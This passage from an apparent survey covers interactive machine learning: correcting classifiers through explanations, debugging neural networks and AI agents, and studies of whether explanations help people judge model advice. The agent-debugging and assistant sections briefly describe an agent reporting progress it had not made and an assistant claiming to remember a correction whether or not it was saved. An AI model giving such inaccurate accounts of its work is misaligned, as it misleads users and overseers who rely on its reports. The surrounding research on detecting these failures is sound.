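| Be sound | People distrust and ignore explanations that seem untrue | Draws its displays from the terms in the classifier's formula |
| Be complete | Users need to see everything that affects a prediction | Lists every word the classifier uses |
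| Don't overwhelm | Attention is limited | Starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | People ignore explanations that they can't use | Lets users add, remove and adjust words in the list |
| Be reversible | A correction may make predictions worse | Has an undo button with no limit |
| Always honour feedback | People stop giving feedback if the system seems to disregard it | Preserves the strength of a correction as new training messages arrive |
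| Show incremental changes | Users need to see what each action did | Marks each rise or fall in confidence and each changed prediction |

Completeness and brevity normally conflict, so EluciDebug makes the classifier small enough for a short explanation to cover all of it. The program chooses the ten words with the highest information gain, meaning those that best separate hockey messages from baseball messages. This also makes it easier for the user to choose a word to adjust, since there are ten at first instead of thousands.

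For each message, EluciDebug shows the relevant words in a cloud. A word's colour shows which folder it is more probable in, and its size depends on the ratio between its probabilities in the two folders. Below the cloud, a chart compares the number of messages in each folder, and the display shows how the words and folder sizes combine to give the classifier's confidence. Users correct the classifier in a separate list of important words. When they type a new word, the program shows how many messages contain it before they decide whether to add it.

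*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, still presents these principles as a basis for exchanging explanations between users and models. But the principles can't make users' corrections accurate. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) reports that when people respond naturally to a model's explanation, their feedback is incomplete and imprecise. For example, they may say that a word should count for more without saying how much. Such feedback can be noisier than ordinary labels. The paper suggests sliders as one way to get more precise corrections, and EluciDebug's adjustable bars work similarly.

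### What happens when a user drags a bar

Each word in the list has one bar for hockey and one for baseball. EluciDebug calculates the probability of a word in a folder as

Pr(word given folder) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

where F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sums cover all the words that the classifier uses. The other term, p, is the small number, normally 1, that naive Bayes adds to every word's count. EluciDebug also uses this pseudo-count for corrections. Dragging the hockey bar for a word upwards increases p for that word in hockey, as if the classifier had seen the word there more often.

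Suppose the classifier uses four words, and each folder contains 20 occurrences of them. "Ice" has appeared three times in hockey and once in baseball, so its probabilities are (1 + 3)/(4 + 20) = 4/24 in hockey and (1 + 1)/(4 + 20) = 2/24 in baseball. If the folders are the same size, a message containing only "ice" has a 4/(4 + 2) = 67% probability of being about hockey. The user considers "ice" much stronger evidence of hockey and drags its hockey bar up, raising p from 1 to 10. Its probability in hockey becomes (10 + 3)/(13 + 20) = 13/33, and the message is now 83% likely to be about hockey.

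The correction also affects words the user didn't touch. The four probabilities in a folder have to add up to 1, so when "ice" gains probability in hockey, the other three words lose some. Suppose "season" has appeared six times in hockey and five times in baseball:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Ice" in hockey | 4/24 = 17% | 13/33 = 39% |
| "Ice" in baseball | 2/24 = 8% | 2/24 = 8% |
| Message with only "ice" | 67% hockey | 83% hockey |
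| "Season" in hockey | 7/24 = 29% | 7/33 = 21% |
| "Season" in baseball | 6/24 = 25% | 6/24 = 25% |
| Message with only "season" | 54% hockey | 46% hockey |

Changing the weight of "ice" can move a message that mentions only "season" from hockey to baseball. Side effects like this often puzzled users of the 2011 sorter. EluciDebug gives each changed prediction a grey background, so the user can at least notice the change and undo the correction if it did more harm than good.

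Without a further adjustment, the correction would fade as the user filed more messages. Suppose the hockey counts grow tenfold, to 200 occurrences in total and 30 of "ice". If p stayed at 10, the probability of "ice" in hockey would be 40/213, or 19%, not much higher than the 15% without the correction. EluciDebug therefore increases the pseudo-counts in proportion to the real counts, so the probability stays at 39% (130/330).

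### Editing words compared with labelling messages

To test EluciDebug, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, so they could improve the classifier only by labelling messages. Everyone started with the ten sorted messages and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

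| | Labels only | Full EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Final F1 score | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score when retrained on all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score for understanding (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People with the full program produced better classifiers than the labels-only group, from about a quarter as many labels. On average, they also added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. If each label or edit counts as one action, F1 rose by 0.34 percentage points per action with the full program, compared with 0.16 for the labels-only group. Users rated the full program more helpful, at 4.8 out of 6 compared with 4.3, and there was no evidence that they found it more work.

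The result reversed when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the messages that participants had labelled. The labels-only group then scored 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the group with the full program. This doesn't show that the word edits were harmful, because the retraining left them out and the labels-only group had supplied nearly four times as many labels.

It does show that the ten-word limit held the labels-only group back. The program chose their words again after each new label but never used more than ten, while people with the full program ended with about 36 on average. The limit was meant to keep the explanations short, so a classifier that doesn't show explanations to users doesn't need it. The full program's users would have done about as well without their edits if their classifiers had used all the words. Their 47 labels gave 0.87 that way, compared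 with 0.85 for their edited classifiers.

That comparison may understate the value of the explanations, which could have helped people choose more useful messages to label. After equal numbers of actions, the labels-only group never did better, even with all words included. Word editing also has a clear advantage when there are hardly any messages to label. Alice, the engineer who wants her colleague's hockey messages in the sports folder, can add "hockey" today, but the season might end before she has enough examples. Someone with hundreds of messages that each take a second to sort would probably gain more from half an hour of labelling than from half an hour of editing words.

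Kulesza and colleagues suggest that combining labelling and editing may be best, but people offered both methods don't always use both. Three people with the full program labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56. The editing tools seem to have drawn attention away from labelling.

### Whether users understood the classifier and could judge it

The 52% higher score for understanding came from a written test. Participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis and were told that a classifier had learned only from these. They then predicted how it would label 12 new messages and gave their reasons. A researcher who did not know which program each participant had used graded only the reasons.

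Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to either sport, which affected the classifier only because they happened to occur in the training messages. People who had used the full program scored 6.8 out of 8 on these words, compared with 2.8 for the others. But only the first group could see a list of the test classifier's important words during the test, like the one in EluciDebug, so some of their advantage may have come from reading it.

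The questions about folder size support this interpretation. The classifier favours the folder with more messages, which a list of words doesn't show. EluciDebug had shown the effect of folder size for every message during the 30-minute task, but its users averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on these questions. The other group averaged 0.6, and the difference could be due to chance. The test is good evidence that people without training can use an explanation when they have one, as they usually do in a program like EluciDebug, but weaker evidence that they had formed a mental model they could use without it.

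People who scored higher on understanding tended to produce more accurate classifiers, but the correlation was modest (0.28). It covered both groups, and users of the full program scored higher on both understanding and accuracy. The correlation could therefore appear even if understanding did nothing to improve anyone's corrections.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing explanations from the effect of editing words, because one group did both and the other did neither. Separating them would require two more groups, one that saw the explanations but couldn't edit them and one that suggested words without seeing explanations. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues separated the two by studying explanations with and without the ability to give feedback. They examined users' perceptions, including whether seeing a model's flaws makes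 people want to fix them, and warned that explanations can promote overreliance or undermine trust.

EluciDebug's users did not have to decide which predictions to trust. It is reasonable to rely more on a more accurate classifier overall, but one with an F1 of 0.85 still mislabels roughly 15 in every 100 messages if the two topics are equally common. The researchers did not measure whether explanations helped users find those mistakes, or whether users accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones.

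Correcting a system may also change how people judge it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) examines this with images, where a correction supplies the one right answer, and with textbook passages, where people can reasonably disagree and a correction brings the system closer to the user's own view. As its title indicates, giving feedback affects both trust and perceived accuracy, and the effect depends on how subjective the task is. A user's impression after half an hour of corrections is therefore a poor substitute for checking the classifier on messages she has not yet sorted.

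## Debugging neural networks and AI agents with explanations

EluciDebug's classifier stored one probability for each word in each folder, so users could correct it by dragging a bar. A neural network instead turns each word into a long list of numbers, combines the lists over several layers, and then calculates the probability of each label. The word "good" may count in a restaurant's favour in one review and against it in another that says "not good", so no single bar could describe its effect. The numbers inside the network also help it process thousands of other words, so changing one by hand would alter unrelated predictions.

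LIME and SHAP can draw a bar showing how much each word contributed to a prediction, but a separate program estimates these bars from the network's behaviour, so dragging one would not change the network. Researchers have therefore had to find other ways to apply a user's corrections to the model.

### Penalising reliance on irrelevant features

Training a network means adjusting its numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss normally measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term that grows when the network relies on features that a person has marked as irrelevant:

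loss = −Σ y(n,k) log ŷ(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σ log ŷ(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σ θ(i)²

The first term is small when the network gives a high probability, ŷ, to the right label k for each example n. In the second term, A(n,d) is 1 if someone has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The gradient after it measures how quickly the network's log probabilities change as that feature changes. The third term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, small, a standard precaution against fitting the training data too closely.

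Most of the experiments set λ₁ to 1,000. A gradient of 0.5 on one marked feature then adds 250 to the loss, while a gradient of 0.01 adds 0.1. Training therefore favours a network that reaches the same answers using other features. If λ₁ is much too high, the penalty far outweighs the first term and the network does no better than guessing.

The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a corner of each image. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% on test images without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy on the test images rose to the level for images without squares.

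A program had marked the square in every training image. Doing this by hand would be a huge job, but far fewer marks may be enough. On small coloured patterns that fitted two rules equally well, marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, switched the network from one rule to the other, provided that every training batch included some of them. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find it hard to say what is irrelevant when the features are individual pixels.

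### Turning a correction into new examples

The gradient penalty requires access to the inside of the model. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a method that works with any model that can learn from examples. They called it CAIPI, after the caipirinha, because it uses LIME. It repeats four steps:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example that would be informative, and shows the model's prediction with a LIME explanation.
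2. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right label.
3. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks it.
4. The program makes several copies of the example with the marked part changed and the label kept, then retrains the model with the copies included.

Suppose a classifier correctly files a message under hockey, but the explanation highlights "Tuesday". After the user marks the word as irrelevant, the program might add copies of the message to the training data that say "Friday", "Sunday" and "Monday" instead, all labelled hockey. Because the label stays the same when the day changes, training on these copies should make the model rely less on the day.

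Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on a set of 70,000 clothing images with misleading squares like those in the digit experiment. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one altered copy of each training image. With more copies, it exceeded the 85% reached with the gradient penalty.

The program simulated these corrections and knew where the squares were, so every correction was accurate and complete. The results therefore show what a model can learn from perfect corrections, which most users could not provide. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight when users are not experts.

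In their study with people, 17 students watched a simulated system learn to classify tiny black-and-white images, but did not correct it. The predictions were the same in all three sessions. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels, and fell to 12% when they did not. The explanations changed the students' beliefs, but unfaithful ones could have changed them just as much.

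Faithfulness matters even more when people act on an explanation. If LIME wrongly reports that "Tuesday" influenced the prediction, the user will correct a fault the model doesn't have and may miss the real one. Teso and Kersting reduced this risk by running LIME ten times and keeping the parts it identified most often. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) applied the method to deep networks. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) used a different way to train its network on feedback, and mentions the concern that post-hoc explanations can be fragile and unfaithful.

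### Switching off learned features

Correcting individual predictions can make a model worse overall, and it addresses only the problems that appear in the examples a user sees. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) instead asked people to judge the features a network had learned. The first part of each network searched a text for 30 learned features, each a pattern of two to four words, and the second part weighted these features to choose a label.

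For each feature, FIND displays a word cloud of the training phrases that activate it most strongly. The user says which label the phrases suggest, if any. If the answer conflicts with how the network uses the feature, FIND disables the feature by multiplying its weights by zero, then retrains only the second part of the network.

Ten crowd workers judged each word cloud, and the majority decided. They are closer to ordinary end users than the participants in most studies of this kind. The numbers in the table are averages over three networks:

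| Task | Features switched off (of 30) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | 11.3 | Two measures of gender bias fell, from 0.250 to 0.163 and from 0.338 to 0.149 |
| Abusive message or not | 12 | Gender bias rose |
| Christian or atheist text | 14.3 | F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages |
| Positive or negative clothing review | 6 | Average F1 rose modestly on reviews of music, restaurants and other products |

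The abuse detector got worse because many of its features mixed abuse with gender, and people could only turn a whole feature on or off, not separate the two patterns inside it. Workers who saw phrases such as "these girls are terrible" reasonably judged them abusive and left the feature on. When one person switched off the 18 features, out of 30, that involved gendered words, bias fell on most measures, but F1 dropped by 4% on one dataset and 1% on another.

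The method also becomes laborious as networks grow. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 768 features at the equivalent stage. The networks behind current assistants are much larger, and no user could review their features one by one.

### Editing the curves of a readable model

For tables of facts about people, a developer can avoid the problem by using a generalised additive model, a readable kind of model that InterpretML offers. Each feature's curve is both the explanation and part of the calculation behind the prediction, so changing the curve has an exact effect. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people select part of a curve and drag, flatten or smooth it, or make it rise steadily.

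A physician on the team used it on a model that predicted which children in a hospital should receive treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model was trained on the records of 26,564 patients. Its risk curve for body temperature had a peak at around 96°F, although there is no medical reason for a child at 96°F to be in more danger than one at 95°F. The curve also had dips at high temperatures. The physician smoothed out the peak and removed the dips, because the model might fail to flag a sick child whose temperature fell in one of the dips.

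Data from the same hospital can't always show whether such an edit was right. In an earlier case, a model learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because patients with asthma received care sooner. This pattern was real in the records, so removing it could lower the model's measured accuracy. But a hospital that used the unedited model to decide whom to admit might deny these patients the care that had protected them. Someone who understands medicine therefore has to decide whether to make the edit.

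GAM Changer has several safeguards against bad edits. It recalculates accuracy after each change, for all patients or for a subgroup, and shows who else the change affects. For example, an edit for very old patients affects more women than men because women live longer. Users can undo any edit, and they must review all of them before saving. Seven data scientists who tried the program found it easy to use and said it met their needs. However, neither they nor the physicians were end users in the sense of patients or members of the public.

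### Flaws that nobody suspected

In the experiments with grey squares, the researchers knew what to correct because they had planted the flaw. A user who doesn't know about a flaw has to recognise it in the explanation first. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on planted clues, then examined whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the clue to someone who didn't know what it was. The three kinds were feature attributions, which highlight parts of the image; concept-based explanations, which measure how much the model responds to an idea such as "striped"; and training-point rankings, which list the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

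None of the three was effective for this purpose, especially when the clue was hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. A blur has no particular location to highlight, and a concept-based method can test for blur only if the user thinks of it, so a user could miss the flaw. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a planted clue when it did not, which could lead a user to spend time correcting a flaw that didn't exist.

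Explanations have also revealed flaws that nobody planted. Experts found the asthma pattern because they could read the model. In FIND's religion task, word clouds showed that the network associated atheism with the names of people who posted often, such as Keith. The clothing reviews had no obvious flaw, yet the workers rejected a feature that responded to phrases such as "my 3 year old", which are common in favourable reviews but don't make them favourable.

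These examples are compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' results, because a name or a bump in a curve is easier to notice and describe than a blur. In the asthma example, people could also read the model directly, so they didn't have to rely on a post-hoc explanation that might be wrong.

People may not correct a model even when they can see something odd in it, because they are good at finding reasons for what they see. In the sepsis model, predicted risk was lowest for children who took about five breaths a minute fewer than normal for their age. Wang, Kale and colleagues decided that this made sense because healthy adults breathe at the lower end of the official normal range. They may be right, but they were using a fact about adults to explain a pattern in children.

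Ross and colleagues suggested a way to look for flaws without knowing them in advance. A program trains one network, marks the features it relied on most, and trains another with a penalty for using them. After several rounds, an expert can compare networks that reach similar accuracy for different reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second network no longer depended on the squares, although some later ones used them again. The expert still has to recognise which reasons are good, but choosing between alternatives may be easier than finding fault with a single explanation.

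### Following what an agent did

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools. A program sends the model some text, called a prompt, and the model replies with an action, such as a web search or a command. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. Some systems divide the work among several agents with different instructions.

A mistake may therefore lie in the model's decisions, the instructions, a tool or the program that connects them. The software can log every step, but the log can be extremely long. Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, cite averages of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (words or word fragments) per run, depending on the agent. Three recent tools try to make such logs manageable:

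| | XAGEN | DiLLS | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Agents, tasks and tool use | Plans, actions and each agent's operations | Prompts, replies, tool use and every change to the code |
| How it summarises | A flowchart, with a score for each task from a language model | Three levels of detail, from the whole plan down to the raw log | One sentence for each event, written by a language model |
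| What the user can change | Feedback and the agents' instructions, before running them again | Nothing, as it only supports diagnosis | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results, while the agent is paused |
| Participants | 8 people from the researchers' organisation | 12 developers of multi-agent systems | 12 computer science students and PhD candidates |

*XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) is a tool designed for people with varying knowledge of AI. In a study, participants had to improve agents that designed a web page or wrote a review of academic literature. They rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction than a combination of raw logs and a commercial monitoring tool. The study did not measure how quickly people found errors or whether their changes fixed them.

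Participants especially liked the flowchart. Some also copied the language model's criticisms into the agents' instructions, and one found its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". This saves effort, but the feedback can sway users, just as AutoCoder's confidence chart swayed people who were supposed to be correcting the program. If the scoring model rates the output wrongly, users may change the agents in ways that raise their scores without improving their work.

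*DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) produced a different kind of summary, partly by prompting the agents to report their own plans and progress. Each participant spent 20 minutes examining one failed run with DiLLS and 20 minutes examining another with a plain log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. They were also more confident in their findings with DiLLS (4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.42).

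The researchers had no definitive list of failures to compare these reports with, so some of the extra ones may not have been real. Participants agreed with each other more when they used DiLLS. With it, 58% of the failures reported in a run were identified by all three people who examined that run, compared with 20% with the plain log. Their diagnoses may have been more accurate, but people who read the same summary would tend to agree even if it was wrong. The study also ended before anyone tried to fix the agents.

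Letting users move from the summary to the log is an important protection because the summary alone can wrongly suggest that the work is going well. One participant saw that an agent had reported progress when it had only found the same article again and had still not got the information it needed. She opened the details and concluded that the agent had not taken its earlier attempts into account.

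AgentStepper had the clearest test, because the researchers knew which bugs had caused the failures. It lets a programmer pause an agent, inspect it and continue one step at a time, as a debugger does with ordinary software. While the agent is paused, the programmer can rewrite its next prompt or replace a tool's result to see what the agent does.

Six participants used AgentStepper and six used ordinary logs. On questions about what an agent had done, their median scores were almost the same, at 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with logs. When they looked for bugs in the programs that ran two other agents, the AgentStepper group found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for the other group. (The researchers excluded one person from these tasks for having used the agents before.) For one bug, a tool reported success although the agent's change had never reached the code, which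 was easy to see in AgentStepper's record of code changes.

For each bug, three of five people with AgentStepper succeeded, compared with one of six without it. Hutter and Pradel describe these differences as statistically significant, but with so few participants, a gap at least this large in the tool's favour would occur about one time in five even if the tool made no difference. Participants worked with recorded runs, so the study did not test whether pausing and editing a live agent helps.

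These tools are therefore promising for developers, but the studies provide little evidence about end users. All the DiLLS participants had built multi-agent systems, and all the AgentStepper participants were studying or researching computer science, although four were unfamiliar with language-model agents. XAGEN's participants varied widely in their experience of developing AI systems, but all worked at the researchers' organisation.

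End users are more likely to meet agents that book travel or order goods on a website. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026), 20 end users gave such tasks to a researcher acting as the agent. The researchers used these sessions to check a list of design considerations, including how an agent explains its activities and how users can control it. They did not measure whether explanations helped people catch mistakes. The timing of explanations matters more for these agents than for an email sorter, because a user who reads the log after an agent has bought the wrong ticket may be unable to undo the purchase.

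### Clearer messages and successful repairs

XAGEN's evaluation relied on ratings, which can improve without a matching improvement in repairs. Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, tested this with error messages for ordinary Python programs. They gave 103 people a short program with one bug and three attempts to fix it. One group saw the standard message. The others saw a version that a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had rewritten as either brief practical advice or a fuller explanation.

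| | Standard | Brief advice | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled participants who fixed the bug | 46% | 54% | 42% |
| More skilled participants who fixed the bug | 68% | 82% | 90% |
| All participants who fixed the bug | 60% | 71% | 73% |

People found the rewritten messages less demanding and less authoritarian in tone, and they rated the brief advice best overall. But the differences in repairs were not statistically significant. That result is weak evidence that the rewrites had no effect, because with about 35 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 30 percentage points or more. The experiment does show that favourable ratings are a poor substitute for measuring repairs. The fuller explanations were meant to support less skilled programmers, who fixed the fewest bugs with them.

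A message's content may matter more than its clarity. For one program, the standard message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewritten versions pointed to the right one. Among more skilled participants, two of the six who saw the standard message fixed this bug, compared with nine of the eleven who saw a rewritten one. These groups are very small, but the result fits the AgentStepper study, where people benefited from seeing a fact that was hard to find in the ordinary log.

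### Correcting an assistant in plain language

Users of a current assistant can simply tell it what it did wrong. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, point out that free text can express reasons that no slider or list of features could capture. A teacher might explain that she prefers one of two answers because its vocabulary suits her pupils. The difficulty is getting this reason into the system's memory and later learning. In a language-model assistant, a correction can go to three places:

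| Where the correction goes | What it changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The text that the model reads before its next reply | Until the conversation ends, or the software drops or shortens its earlier parts |
| A stored instruction | The text that the software adds to later conversations | Until someone edits or deletes it |
| The network's weights (its adjustable numbers) | The model itself, usually for all its users | Until the developer trains or releases another version |

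A correction typed into a chat affects only that conversation, unless the assistant also saves it. The network's reply changes because its input now includes the correction, but the network itself stays the same.

Many assistants can save an instruction, such as "list who is responsible for each task in a meeting summary". The user can usually read, edit and delete it, so this feature meets some of the principles behind EluciDebug. But EluciDebug calculated exactly how much weight a correction would have, whereas a language model processes a stored instruction along with everything else in the conversation, and may follow it in one reply but not in the next.

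The weights change only if the developer trains the model again. Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers, and Dix and colleagues note that this data normally shows which answer someone preferred but not why. A user's comment might contribute to such training months later, mixed with feedback from many other people, but the user has no practical way to find out whether it did.

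An assistant can reply "Understood, I'll remember that" whether or not the software stored an instruction, so the reply doesn't show that anything was saved. The user can check the list of saved instructions in the settings. She can then start a new conversation, which doesn't contain the original correction, and ask again for a meeting summary that the assistant got wrong before. Because the assistant's answers can vary between runs, she can also repeat the request with the instruction switched off to see whether the instruction made the difference.

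One good result is not enough to show that the assistant follows an instruction reliably. If it follows the instruction in 80% of conversations, it will pass three checks in a row 51% of the time, but ten in a row only 11% of the time. The user should also repeat a few requests that the assistant used to handle well, because an instruction to keep summaries short might remove a decision she needed to see along with the unnecessary detail she complained about.

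## Whether explanations help people judge a model's predictions

Someone who corrects an assistant can repeat a request to see whether the correction worked, but many decisions come only once. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a prediction model has to accept or reject it for the patient in front of her. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether explanations help people make this choice, usually in the following way:

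1. They choose cases with known answers, such as reviews that are clearly positive or negative.
2. They make sure that some of the model's advice is wrong, often on a fifth or a quarter of the cases.
3. They assign people at random to see the advice alone or the advice with an explanation.
4. They compare how often each group accepts right advice and wrong advice.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports improved accuracy in its title, but its participants saw only correct advice. Anything that made them agree with the advice more often, such as a more attractive display, would have made them more accurate. Testing whether explanations help people judge predictions therefore requires showing them incorrect advice too.

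Accuracy, agreement with the model and reported trust can also change in different directions. As in the earlier example of 100 answers, people who accept more of the model's advice, right or wrong, become more accurate only if the model is usually right. Trust ratings may not follow accuracy or agreement, because people typically rate the whole system once, after making dozens of decisions.

Some outcomes also depend partly on luck. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) describe two identical loan applications that receive identical advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, relying on the advice was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people relied on themselves or the model according to which was more likely to be right, given what they knew at the time. Comparing acceptance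 rates over many cases is still informative, since luck should affect both groups about equally.

### Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong advice

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband and colleagues tested whether an explanation needs any content to increase trust. Thirty people tried a prototype that recommended food. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw "placebic" ones, which have the form of a reason but convey no information. Placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. It also measured how much people said they trusted the system, not whether they accepted bad recommendations.

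Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations increase satisfaction whether or not they are correct. A survey that compares a new type of explanation with no explanation will therefore tend to favour the new type, even if the explanation is poor.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured people's decisions. They noticed that in earlier studies, explanations appeared to help mainly when the model was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%, so participants would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave.

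To avoid this, the researchers picked cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 paid online workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words chosen by LIME or a person. For logic questions, they were short arguments that a researcher adapted from a test-preparation book or wrote in the same style. Everyone who had the model's help also saw its confidence, so the experiment tested what explanations add to that.

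Explanations did not detectably improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks beyond showing them the model's answer and confidence. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME's highlights supported that answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. People still liked some of the explanations. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlights chosen by a person found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

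Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less because they saw the right answer after each decision.

### Seeing inside a simple model

LIME only approximates a model, so a more faithful explanation might have worked better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this with a linear model of apartment prices. A linear model's formula is a perfectly faithful explanation of its predictions.

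Their four experiments had 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 paid online workers estimated the prices of 12 apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but every version gave the same predictions. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

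People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow those predictions significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high because its linear formula adds the same amount for an extra bathroom however few bedrooms there are. People who could see the formula corrected the model less than people who could not, although one might expect them to be more likely to notice this problem.

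The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model's mistakes better in an experiment where they estimated each price before seeing the model. Understanding how a model calculates its predictions therefore doesn't ensure that people notice when the calculation doesn't apply.

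### Thinking before seeing the advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the system and those that encourage them to consider the evidence for themselves. The second kind includes cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick decisions so that people think more carefully.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with 199 paid online workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one.

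Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The others used one of three forcing designs: they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, made their own choice first, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
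| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on these meals than people with no AI. It also appears to have reduced acceptance of right advice, since accuracy over all the meals hardly changed. The figures imply that people accepted right advice on about 72% of the relevant meals when they saw it immediately and 67% with forcing. They were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice with forcing, up from about 1.1 times without it, and the share of accepted advice that was right rose from about 77% to 81%. Forcing thus made people modestly better at telling right advice from wrong, which the overall accuracy figures do not show.

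However, every group that received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation itself helped or did harm. It shows only the effect of changing when and how people see explained advice.

In this experiment, people who reported more trust in the AI tended to do worse when it was wrong. The forcing designs were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort. Among them, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

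### Doctors and other experts

People paid a small amount to judge meals may not try very hard, and they have no special training. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some of the advice they received came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray influenced the model.

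Without any model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice changed this as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased advice did considerable harm, and the explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from it. Clinicians did about two points better with explanations than without them, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

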